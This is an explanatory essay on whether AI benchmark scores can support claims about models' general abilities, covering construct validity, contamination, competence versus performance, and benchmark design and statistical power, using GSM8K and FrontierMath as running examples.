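# Defenses of reading AI benchmark scores as measures of general abilities

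## From test scores to claims about ability

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A benchmark score records how one model did on those items under one set of conditions. Researchers, forecasters and companies usually also read it as a sign of an ability, such as mathematical reasoning or general capability. An ability (or capability) here means a lasting property of a model that would explain or predict its success on many tasks, including tasks nobody has tried it on. Critics object that a finite test cannot support such a broad conclusion. Defenders have several answers, but they do not all defend the same claim, because "this score measures an ability" can mean anything from a modest extrapolation to a judgment of the model as a whole.

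### What a benchmark consists of

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a simple benchmark of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems, with roughly 1,000 set aside for testing. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. Four batches of 24 make 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 divided by 16, or 6. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) scored a model by the percentage of problems for which its final number was right. They also noted that some solutions reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so a correct answer to the cookie problem doesn't by itself show that the model reasoned correctly.

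Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and separated what each one's designers wanted to measure from the task they set and the metric they used to score it. In GSM8K, the task is answering word problems, the metric is an exact match with the correct number, and the designers wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Psychologists call a property that a test is meant to measure, but that nobody can observe directly, a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the test score as a measure of the construct. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, gives an everyday example of a measure that lacks it. LinkedIn runs puzzle games and sends players messages comparing their smartness with that of chief executives, based on how fast they finished.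 Even if the times are accurate, they are a poor measure of who is smarter. Only 53.4% of the 445 benchmark articles in the review offered any evidence of construct validity.

### Four claims from one score

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. For each problem, the model submits a short program that returns its answer, and it gets 1 point if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Tier 4 has 43 problems, but scores normally cover only the 41 that are private, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers.

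People might conclude any of the following from that number:

1. GPT-6 Astra solved these problems.
2. It would solve most other problems drawn in the same way, that is, problems that similar experts wrote to the same brief.
3. It is good at mathematics.
4. It is generally capable.

Claims 1 and 2 belong to a task-level reading, which treats a score as a fact about how a model does on these items or others drawn in the same way. Claims 3 and 4 belong to an ability-level reading, which treats the score as showing how much of an ability the model has, and so how it would do on different tasks. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, illustrate the difference with a system that does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Inferring that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook is a much shorter step than inferring that it reasons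 about mathematics like a human expert. They argue that the wider the gap between the measurement and the claim, the stronger the evidence has to be. They add that a test too weak to support a broad claim may still be good evidence for a narrower one.

Even **Claim 1, that the model solved these problems,** requires a correct answer key. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems; in Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the original 50 and removed 7. The claim also requires a description of the test conditions, which can greatly affect scores. On FrontierMath, a model can run Python code and use up to a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places a model in environments it has not met before, OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, using its own testing software with two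 settings changed. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, got 62.7% with its standard software, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Neither score is wrong, but each is incomplete without a description of how the model was tested.

**Claim 2 is that the model would solve other problems like these.** For this claim, the 41 problems are a sample. If they were drawn at random from a large stock of such problems, 40 successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 87% to just under 100% (a 95% confidence interval). Even the low end is very high, so sample size is a minor worry here. How the designers chose the problems can matter more. Bean and colleagues give the example of exams that forbid calculators. Examiners pick numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so results on those questions would not predict how well a model handles larger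 numbers.

The other threat to claim 2 is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems without having seen them, and a random 20 of the 100 are in its training data with their answers. About 8 of those 20 will be problems it could not otherwise have solved. If it has memorized the answers, it will score about 68, but it will still solve only 60% of new problems.

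The direct check for contamination is to write new problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 problems to match GSM8K, without help from any language model. People who tried to spot the one new problem among five succeeded 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and the models most likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to fall further. The leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both sets. Even Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. Contamination had inflated some scores, but it did not come close to fully explaining any of them.

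Results on new items are not always so reassuring. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have appeared in the model's training data, so it built a second set using flaws from the previous three months. The model scored 39% on that set. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so the drop does not measure contamination, but it does show that the perfect score on the old set was a poor guide to performance on the new one.

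The question is more pressing for FrontierMath because OpenAI paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the 300 questions it commissioned and can see the statements and solutions of all but 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the older version of Tier 4. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved five of the 20 problems OpenAI could not see (25%) and three of the 28 it could (11%). Memorization would produce the opposite pattern, though the counts are tiny. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem in all, so it missed at most one of the problems OpenAI had never seen. Claim 2 looks well supported.

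**Claim 3 is that the model is good at mathematics.** Establishing this requires evidence from other kinds of mathematical work, not just more problems of the same sort. FrontierMath covers most major branches of mathematics, but every item has a definite answer that a program can return, and mathematicians also prove theorems and decide which questions are worth asking. GSM8K has the same problem on a smaller scale. Bean and colleagues judge it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, and become doubtful only when people take its results as evidence of "logical reasoning" rather than of the ability to solve "math problems".

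For GPT-6 Astra, some of that other evidence exists. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, assembles 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra settled two of them, for a score of 3%. Because no mathematician had settled any of the 68, this low score is a poor reason to call the model bad at mathematics, but it does rule out reading 97.6% as "nearly all the mathematical ability there is". The same model also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best figure of 240. Claim 3 therefore seems right, but in good part because of these theorems, and the Tier 4 score alone would have been much weaker evidence for it.

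**Claim 4: it is generally capable.** This claim needs evidence that models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well at quite different things. The usual evidence is a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. If four models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a mathematics test and, in the same order, 30, 45, 65 and 85 on a coding test, the correlation is almost 1. If the coding scores were in reverse order, it would be almost −1. A correlation near 0 means that a model's mathematics score is almost no help in guessing its coding score.

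When scores on many tests correlate with one another, statisticians can often calculate a single quantity for each model, called a common factor, that accounts for much of the pattern. Mathematics might correlate 0.72 with coding and 0.63 with reading, for example, while coding correlates 0.56 with reading. One factor that correlates 0.9 with mathematics, 0.8 with coding and 0.7 with reading reproduces all three figures, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The arithmetic doesn't show what the factor is. It might be a general ability, or it might reflect how much computing power each developer could afford.

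OpenAI introduces GPT-6 Astra as the world's most intelligent model, which goes even further than claim 4. The tables in the same announcement give this mixed support. The score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 83.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The score on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates by combining many benchmarks into one number, rose only from 60.9 to 61.2, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the index barely moved because the new model gained 6 points on a hard academic exam and did better on long office projects, but scored lower on a test of tasks from 44 occupations and did slightly worse in customer support and scientific programming.

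Epoch AI's capability index ranks the same two models in the opposite order. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra came first with 166 and Fable 5.1 had 164, though Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software part. OpenAI lists both FrontierMath Tier 4 and Artificial Analysis index scores for five models, and the correlation between the two is about −0.2. Five models of nearly equal strength are too few and too alike to show how scores relate across models in general, including weak ones. But anyone choosing among these five would learn nothing useful about their general standing from the mathematics score.

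Ordinary work also tests claim 4. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the successors of the two rivals, real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. A model can miss that standard and still be capable of a great deal, so the result counts more against a careless version of claim 4 than against the claim itself.

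### The challenge to general benchmarks

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, deny that any dataset can stand for a general ability such as "language understanding". Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world but has only an odd selection of rooms and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outdoors. They argue that a benchmark is likewise always specific, finite and tied to a context, because particular people assembled it from what was available to them. The designers of GLUE, a well-known test of language understanding, started with 30 proposals from colleagues and narrowed them down partly on grounds such as licensing. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test of machine vision, 45% of the images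 came from the United States and about 1% from China. Success on such limited samples is not success at language or vision in general, and enlarging the samples would not solve the problem because they would still be finite and tied to a context. Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and study broader capabilities by other means, such as audits and error analysis. In effect, they accept that a benchmark score can support claims 1 and 2, but not claims 3 and 4.

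Part of this objection is about how people built particular benchmarks, and more careful design could answer it. The deeper part applies to any dataset, but it cannot rest only on the fact that datasets are finite, because a pollster can properly draw conclusions about a country from a thousand people. But the pollster samples from something like a list of the population, and nobody has a list of all the tasks that count as mathematics, let alone of all tasks. A defender of claims 3 and 4 therefore needs another reason to expect that success on the tested items will carry over to the rest.

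The defenses differ in the reason they offer, and so in which of the four claims they support. Better test design bears most directly on claims 1 and 2. Success on tasks that a model was not trained for is evidence for claim 3, and the correlation between scores on dissimilar benchmarks is the main evidence for claim 4. Defenders who cite human intelligence tests or animal test batteries argue by precedent that scores can support claims as broad as 3 and 4. The argument that science and forecasting need ability terms, if it succeeds, shows that claims like 3 and 4 are worth making, but not whether they are true of GPT-6 Astra.

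## What it means to say that a model has an ability

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 grade-school word problems. A tester then changes only the names in the problems, replacing Beth with Ngozi, for example, and the model solves just 70. One observer concludes that the model can do grade-school mathematics but that unfamiliar names trip it up. Another concludes that it never could, and had merely learned what familiar problems look like. They agree about the scores but disagree about what it means for a model to have an ability, so an argument that convinces one of them may not convince the other.

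### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish what someone can do (competence) from what they do on a given occasion (performance). The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that comparisons between people and machines need it too. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall.

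The same approach can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since signing doesn't require a human vocal tract, his failure was much better evidence that chimpanzees lack competence in language than their failure to speak.

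Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence for machines as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily suspect language models of succeeding without competence but seldom consider that a competent model might fail. Yet factors unrelated to an ability can easily worsen a model's results. In one comparison, people beat models at understanding sentences nested inside one another, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher gave the models a few worked examples, the models did as well as the people or better. Models may also fail a problem when they have to answer at once but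 solve it when they can write out their steps.

An unusual name could be an obstacle of this sort, because the model's software may split it into several fragments or because it may also be an ordinary word, like Will or Mark. A tester could check by telling the model to replace every name with a letter before it starts. If names were the obstacle, the score should return to about 90. If the score stays at 70, and the 20 lost problems turn out to be ones that appear all over the internet, the model is more like the cheating student. A defender can't blame each failure on some unnamed obstacle, because then no result could count as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

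Millière and Rathkopf also warn against denying that a model has a competence just because its method isn't human. A model with a general procedure for adding is competent at addition even if no person adds that way, whereas a model that has memorized a huge table of sums is not, since the table doesn't help with sums it leaves out.

### Success if the model tried

Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. They don't think reliable success alone is enough. They imagine Kevin, who correctly sorts a batch of Ming vases from forgeries. He hasn't shown that he can detect forgeries if he has seen these vases before with their labels, or if he is picking out the battered ones, which happen to be the forgeries in this batch.

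Nobody knows whether a language model literally tries to do anything, so Harding and Sharadin count an answer as an attempt at a task if that is the best explanation of the answer. Their behavioral test is that the answer should change when something relevant to the task changes and stay the same when something irrelevant does. A model that is really adding will answer 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", give a different answer for 24 + 34, and still answer 57 if the question is about "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to reply 57 to everything also gets the original sum right, but its answer doesn't change with the numbers. The evaluator discards answers that fail the test and checks whether the model succeeds reliably on the rest under at least one set of conditions, such as one style of prompt.

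In the word problems, only the numbers are relevant, not the names. Suppose that, of 100 problems, the model gets 70 right with either set of names, 20 right only with the original names, and 10 wrong both times, giving the same wrong answer twice in five of those 10. Discarding the problems where the answer changed with the names leaves 75. If the answers to those 75 also change when the numbers do, the model has succeeded on 70 of the 75 problems it "tried", or 93%. So it has the ability, and its trouble with names has slightly improved its score.

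That result is hard to accept. A careless pupil who gets a sum right in one wording and wrong in another has surely tried both times, yet this test would discard the failure. Harding and Sharadin partly guard against the problem by treating the evidence as weaker the more answers the evaluator has to discard, and by allowing that detecting an attempt may require looking inside the model. Their account works better for outright memorization. A model that had only stored the answers would keep repeating them after the numbers changed, so every answer would fail the test and the 90% would be no evidence of ability.

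Some machine learning researchers define capability in ways that lead to different conclusions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a model as having a capability only if its average performance stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. The word-problem model fails the second condition. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over a group of similar items. By that definition, the model would have a high level of capability on problems with familiar names and a lower level on the rest, and there would be no need to choose between the two.

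*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, adds a way to find which step fails. The researchers give the model the results of earlier steps, sometimes correct and sometimes false, and measure the effect on the final step. In the cookie problem, a tester could tell the model that there are 96 cookies and check whether it can now divide them among 16 people, whatever the baker's name. If it can, the new name was disrupting an earlier step, not the division.

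All these methods depend on knowing which changes matter to the ability, which is easy for adding two numbers but not for mathematical reasoning. Making a word problem longer or adding an irrelevant fact might only distract the model, or handling such changes might be part of reasoning well. Deciding which requires an account of the construct and of what it takes for a test to measure it.

### Three accounts of construct validity

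Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, held that saying what a construct is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They called the system of laws a nomological network. Some laws connect constructs with one another, and at least some must involve things people can observe. In their illustration, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, the scores should also correlate with other signs of anxiety, and they do, at 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers say he is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which counts against the idea that the test measures ambition.

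On this network account, a word-problem score measures mathematical reasoning if it behaves as the theory of mathematical reasoning implies. Most people's theory would imply that a model with a high score also does well on other mathematics tests, and that changing the names in a problem has no effect, so the drop is a failed prediction. The problems may be poor, or the construct may need narrowing to something like "skill with familiar kinds of story", and the drop alone doesn't show which. The verdict also depends on whose network is used. Cronbach and Meehl write that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'". They point out that if one psychologist counts repressed hostility as aggressiveness and another counts only open assault, the same evidence can convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't.

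Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane turned from the construct to the conclusions that people draw from a score. On their inferential account, a test isn't valid or invalid in itself. An interpretation of its scores is valid to the degree that evidence supports each step from the score to the conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this to machine learning, using Kane's comparison with a bridge that a single failing span can bring down. They name the steps as follows:

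- Generalization is the step to claim 2 about GPT-6 Astra, and is safe if the items are a large enough random sample and independent of the model.
- Extrapolation leads to other benchmarks for the same task, and is safe if performance holds up on them.
- Conceptualization leads to the task itself, such as classifying images, and is safe if the benchmark captures what matters about that task.

When the evidence for a step is weak, researchers should narrow the conclusion. Researchers who rebuilt the ImageNet test with new photographs found that models did 11% to 14% worse but ranked in the same order. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are a fair guide to which of two models is better at classifying images, but a poor guide to how often either will be right elsewhere. The conclusion drawn from the word-problem score may need narrowing too. The 90% figure does not hold for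 problems with other names, but if rival models lose about as much, their ranking stays the same.

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden set a more demanding standard in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). On their causal account, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this standard because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury, however people interpret the reading. Word problems would meet it only if models had something that amounts to mathematical reasoning and having more of it produced higher scores.

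A drop in a model's score when problems use strange names can't settle whether the test measures reasoning. It does, though imperfectly, if a reasoning mechanism produces the answers and the strange names interfere with it. It doesn't if the answers come from stored text, even if scores on the test correlate with scores on every other mathematics test. A single model can also use both reasoning and stored text. Millière and Rathkopf describe work on small networks trained to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A network could already contain a general method for these sums while memorized answers still interfered with its results.

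### Which account suits language models

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues for the network account by comparing it with its rivals. The causal account requires abilities to exist inside models, and it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning and not just behave as if it did. Research on models' internals has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or a particular landmark. A defender could treat the ability as the behavior itself, but behavior on one task doesn't cause behavior on another. That leaves only a pattern of correlations, which the network account already offers. The inferential account avoids these difficulties but doesn't help researchers much in saying what reasoning is, and Kane himself thought that conclusions about theoretical constructs typically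 need a network. The network account gives a term like "reasoning" a meaning without settling whether abilities exist inside models. It is also easier to apply to models than to people, because one model can take any number of tests.

The case against the causal account is the weaker half of this argument. It shows that causal claims about abilities are hard to establish, not that people can stop making them. Saying that a model solved a problem because it reasons well, for example, is a causal claim. Borsboom and colleagues insist that correlations are never enough, however large. Freiesleben replies that researchers have to check correlations anyway, since a common cause would produce them, and that even without a common cause, a good fit partly justifies using human terms. This reply works if the goal is to predict how a model will do on new tasks, but explaining the model's success still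 requires knowing the cause.

Freiesleben would start building the network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human abilities, which groups narrow tasks under broad abilities such as reasoning and places a general factor above them. This is partly because psychologists have tested that model extensively, and partly because people who hear that an AI model "reasons" will take the word in its human sense. But whether AI models have anything like human abilities is part of the dispute, and defining reasoning by its place in the human mind seems to assume that they do.

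Researchers can borrow relations between human abilities to study models, as long as they accept that those relations may not hold in models. For example, people who reason well also tend to have good working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, so this relation may not hold for them. Millière and Rathkopf also defend this kind of borrowing, provided that researchers use human abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as conditions that a model has to meet.

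When models' scores don't correlate as people's do, Freiesleben advises researchers to suspect the benchmarks first, because many are badly made. This is sensible, but if researchers kept revising the benchmarks until the scores matched the human pattern, they would have produced the match themselves, and it would not be evidence about the models. If they revise the network instead, they change what "reasoning" means, as Freiesleben accepts, and the word loses the human sense that was a reason for borrowing the network. Researchers can therefore borrow the network safely only if they commit in advance to the correlations they expect and to what counts as a sound benchmark.

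A psychological test isn't a safe model for a benchmark just because it is well known. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test their measures against a network, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. His complaint is about common practice, not the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model in particular.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

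Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim that someone wants to make. It may concern a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a certain textbook, or it may concern a construct. Applied to the word-problem model, their scheme gives the following:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the drop does to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves about 90% of problems with familiar names | The items cover the intended range of problems (content validity) | Little, unless memorization is the cause |
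| It solves about 90% whatever the names | The result holds in other settings (external validity) | Refutes it |
| It will do well on the problems that pupils send to a tutoring service | Scores predict success on those problems (criterion validity) | Weakens it, since pupils will use all sorts of names |
| It is good at mathematical reasoning | Scores reflect the parts of reasoning, agree with other tests of it, and don't just track something else, such as memory (construct validity) | Counts against it, unless the names are only an obstacle |

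Salaudeen and colleagues add consequential validity, which concerns what happens when people act on the score, for example by replacing a school's tutors with the model.

They apply the scheme to GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions and do much better on them than non-experts, so a high score is reasonable evidence that a model can answer specialized questions of this type, although some topics may be missing. A claim about scientific questions in general would need more evidence, such as a correlation with results on real graduate exams. The paper that introduced GPQA had not tested for any such correlation. A claim about general reasoning has the least support, because the paper had not compared GPQA scores with scores on other reasoning tests, and a model might do well by knowing or remembering a lot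 of science.

Salaudeen and colleagues regard an explicit network as vital for claims about constructs, which include claims 3 and 4 about GPT-6 Astra, and in 2025 they found that AI research still lacked one. But they think some useful inferences don't require one. If scores on olympiad problems reliably predict scores on linear algebra, someone who needs a model for linear algebra can rely on the olympiad scores without knowing whether either test measures mathematical reasoning.

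## Criteria for a benchmark worth repairing

An olympiad score cannot predict anything reliably if the answer key is wrong or the test has too few problems. Such faults are common, and some researchers have concluded that the usual way of building benchmarks cannot be fixed. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, accept most of the complaints but argue for repairing the tests. They say a benchmark should be valid, be reliably annotated, have enough statistical power, and not reward socially biased models.

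### The task and the benchmark

By the time Bowman and Dahl wrote, models had approached or passed human scores on all nine tasks in the language benchmark GLUE. In 2019 the organizers of its successor, SuperGLUE, invited other researchers to submit tasks but had to leave most out, because Google's language model BERT already did at least as well on them as a majority vote of paid annotators. By 2021 newer models had also caught up with humans on the eight tasks where BERT had fallen short. Yet leading models still failed simple questions about the skills these tests were supposed to cover. High scores no longer showed that a model understood language, and they left almost no room for a better model to score higher.

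Bowman and Dahl distinguish a task from a benchmark. They define a task as a language skill exercised in a set format, such as answering multiple-choice questions about a passage. A benchmark tests that skill with particular items, a particular kind of text and a scoring rule. Cosmos, for example, tests reading comprehension by the share of correct answers to questions about a sample of personal stories in English. Bowman and Dahl admit there is no general way to prove that a benchmark faithfully measures its task. But they see no choice except to strengthen the link between the two, because researchers can only run concrete benchmarks.

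Better answer keys and better samples of items therefore mainly support claims 1 and 2, about these problems and others like them. Bowman and Dahl ask for slightly more than claim 2. They want a clear improvement on a valid benchmark to carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task on the same kind of text, even one that other people built differently. That amounts to claim 3 for a skill as narrow as understanding English stories, but not for mathematics or reasoning as a whole, and it does not support claim 4. Raji and colleagues, whose paper came later, would also keep benchmarks for well-defined tasks, so the two sides disagree little on this point.

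### Good items and correct answers

A benchmark is valid, for Bowman and Dahl, if a clearly higher score is strong evidence that a model is better at the task. They know of no simple test for this, but they give three minimum conditions:

- The items cover the full range of words and constructions that people use in the chosen kind of text.
- There is a plausible way in which the items test every language skill that the task calls for.
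- The items contain so few accidental clues that a model cannot approach human scores without those skills.

If annotators who have to write false statements about a passage usually do it by adding "not", a model could score well by looking for that word and ignoring the passage.

No common source of items easily meets all three conditions. Questions people typed into a search engine reflect what they thought it could answer. Experts tend to write items about what experts already study. Paid non-experts write a wider variety, but many of their items are repetitive and easy. Bowman and Dahl therefore favor a mixed approach, in which non-experts write the items and experts fill gaps and remove clues. In a talk with the same title, Bowman reported that reviewing items as they came in and banning overused patterns improved the data. It was easy to remove a specific clue this way, but harder to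 make models trained on the data do better on other datasets.

Reliable annotation means that the recorded answers are right. Some errors come from carelessness or vague instructions, and more annotators or better instructions can largely fix those. Legitimate disagreement is harder to fix. For example, people disagree about whether someone who ate a burrito ate a sandwich. Most American English speakers would say no, but some pedants and regulators have said yes. In one study that Bowman and Dahl cite, 20% of items across several datasets that ask such questions were significantly ambiguous. Ambiguous items can make a model look superhuman because the answer key records the majority view. A model trained on thousands of answers can learn to predict that view, while each person answers according to their own understanding of the words. Designers can drop ambiguous items, accept more than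 one answer, or ask the model to predict how people's answers divide.

*BenchMarker* (2026) surveyed 39 papers introducing multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23% reported no quality control. In several of those, the designers took questions from human exams and assumed they were sound, though some were flawed.

The criterion about social bias is more about preventing harm than measurement. A model can sometimes score higher by relying on stereotypes in a benchmark's source text, and nobody knows how to remove all bias from a dataset. Bowman and Dahl propose attaching separate bias tests to each benchmark and pressing researchers to report the results. SuperGLUE already required researchers to run a test for gender bias, but most papers left out the result.

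Bowman's talk also described BBQ, a bias test then in preparation that AI companies now often use. Its accuracy score may not be a valid measure of bias. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ's accuracy rankings resemble those of reasoning benchmarks more than those of other bias benchmarks. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. BBQ has a separate bias score, but companies more often report accuracy, often as their only bias result.

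### How many items a test needs

A benchmark has enough statistical power if it is likely to detect any difference that matters between two models. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5% risk of seeing one where none exists. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) reports that three GLUE tasks fell short of this standard. The smallest had 147 test items, so a new model would have had to beat the best existing one by about 5.3 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Papers claimed an average improvement of 1.7 points on that task.

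Bowman and Dahl argue that this problem gets worse as models improve. A rise from 80% to 81% removes 5% of a model's errors, and so does a rise from 98% to 98.1%. They cite Card and colleagues for the claim that detecting the second gain requires two orders of magnitude more items than detecting the first, but the formulas that Card and colleagues recommend give a much smaller increase.

Suppose first that each model answers its own random sample of items. The number of items that each model needs is then roughly

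n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and 7.85 follows from the 80% and 5% standards. The second gain is a tenth the size of the first, and squaring it multiplies the requirement by 100. But the quantity in square brackets, which reflects how much the scores vary by chance, falls from 0.314 to 0.038, because a model that is nearly always right has little room to vary. This takes back a factor of about 8, leaving 12. Put another way, it takes roughly the same number of errors to notice that 5% of them have gone, and errors are ten times rarer at 98%.

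In practice both models usually answer the same items, so only the items on which they disagree help to tell them apart. Card and colleagues fitted a formula to the results of leading models on GLUE. It implies that the two models would disagree on about 12.5% of items in the first case and 1.6% in the second.

| Design | Items to detect 80% → 81% | Items to detect 98% → 98.1% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
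| Each model gets its own items | 24,600 per model | 300,000 per model | 12 times |
| Both models get the same items | 9,800 | 126,000 | 13 times |

The increase with shared items would be 100-fold only if two models that are right 98% of the time disagreed as often as two that are right 80% of the time, which is very unlikely. So Bowman and Dahl overstate the increase about eightfold. They are still right that a test for highly accurate models has to be very large, and the "100k+" items Bowman mentions in his talk is close to the last figure in the table. But the error makes repair look more expensive than it is. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 items, with ten people labeling each, would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour. At the same rates, 126,000 items would cost just under $300,000.

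Writing harder items instead keeps scores away from the ceiling. This worked for FrontierMath Tier 4, but only for a while. A successor to GPT-6 Astra could beat its score there by at most one problem, and no statistical test could distinguish that gain from luck.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest anyone has reached. By its index, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks were highly saturated. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index divides the gap between the top models by a margin of error that shrinks as the test grows. Keeping the test items private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation of a valid benchmark can be good news, because it may mean that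 models have mastered the task.

Adding questions also helps less when another language model grades the answers. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, using model judges that marked each answer from 0 to 5. Judges differ in which systems they favor, and adding questions does not remove a single judge's bias. With one current model as the judge, no number of questions could raise reliability (the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between systems) to the conventional 0.8, but 30 questions were enough with five judges. When Anand instead asked judges only which of two answers was better, one judge was enough. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so designers need to show each pair in both orders.

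### Choosing items that models fail

Bowman and Dahl argue that keeping only the items a current model gets wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. They criticize DynaBench, a project that ensured its test would be hard for a particular model by collecting items from people asked to fool that model.

Keeping only the items that a reference model fails isn't sufficient, because the remaining items may no longer represent the task. If the reference model handles negation well, for example, items about negation may disappear, and a new model that handles negation badly won't score lower for it. The method can also favor a model that fails different items from the reference model over one that fails fewer items. If model A fails 100 of 1,000 candidate items, those 100 become the benchmark, and A scores 0%. Model B also fails 100 of the original 1,000, but only 40 of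 them are ones that A failed, so B scores 60%. Model C fails just 70, all of which A failed too, so it scores 30%. C scores half as high as B on the benchmark, even though it is the best of the three on the full set, with 93% against 90% for A and B.

The method is also unnecessary, because designers can deal with accidental clues, wrong answers and small test sets directly, and a test can meet the criteria even if current models already solve some of its items. Bowman and Dahl still see a use for adversarial contests alongside ordinary benchmarks, and Bowman's talk calls the approach a promising way to find faults in models. A collection of a model's failures can help someone fix the model, but the model's score on that collection is a poor estimate of how often it fails.

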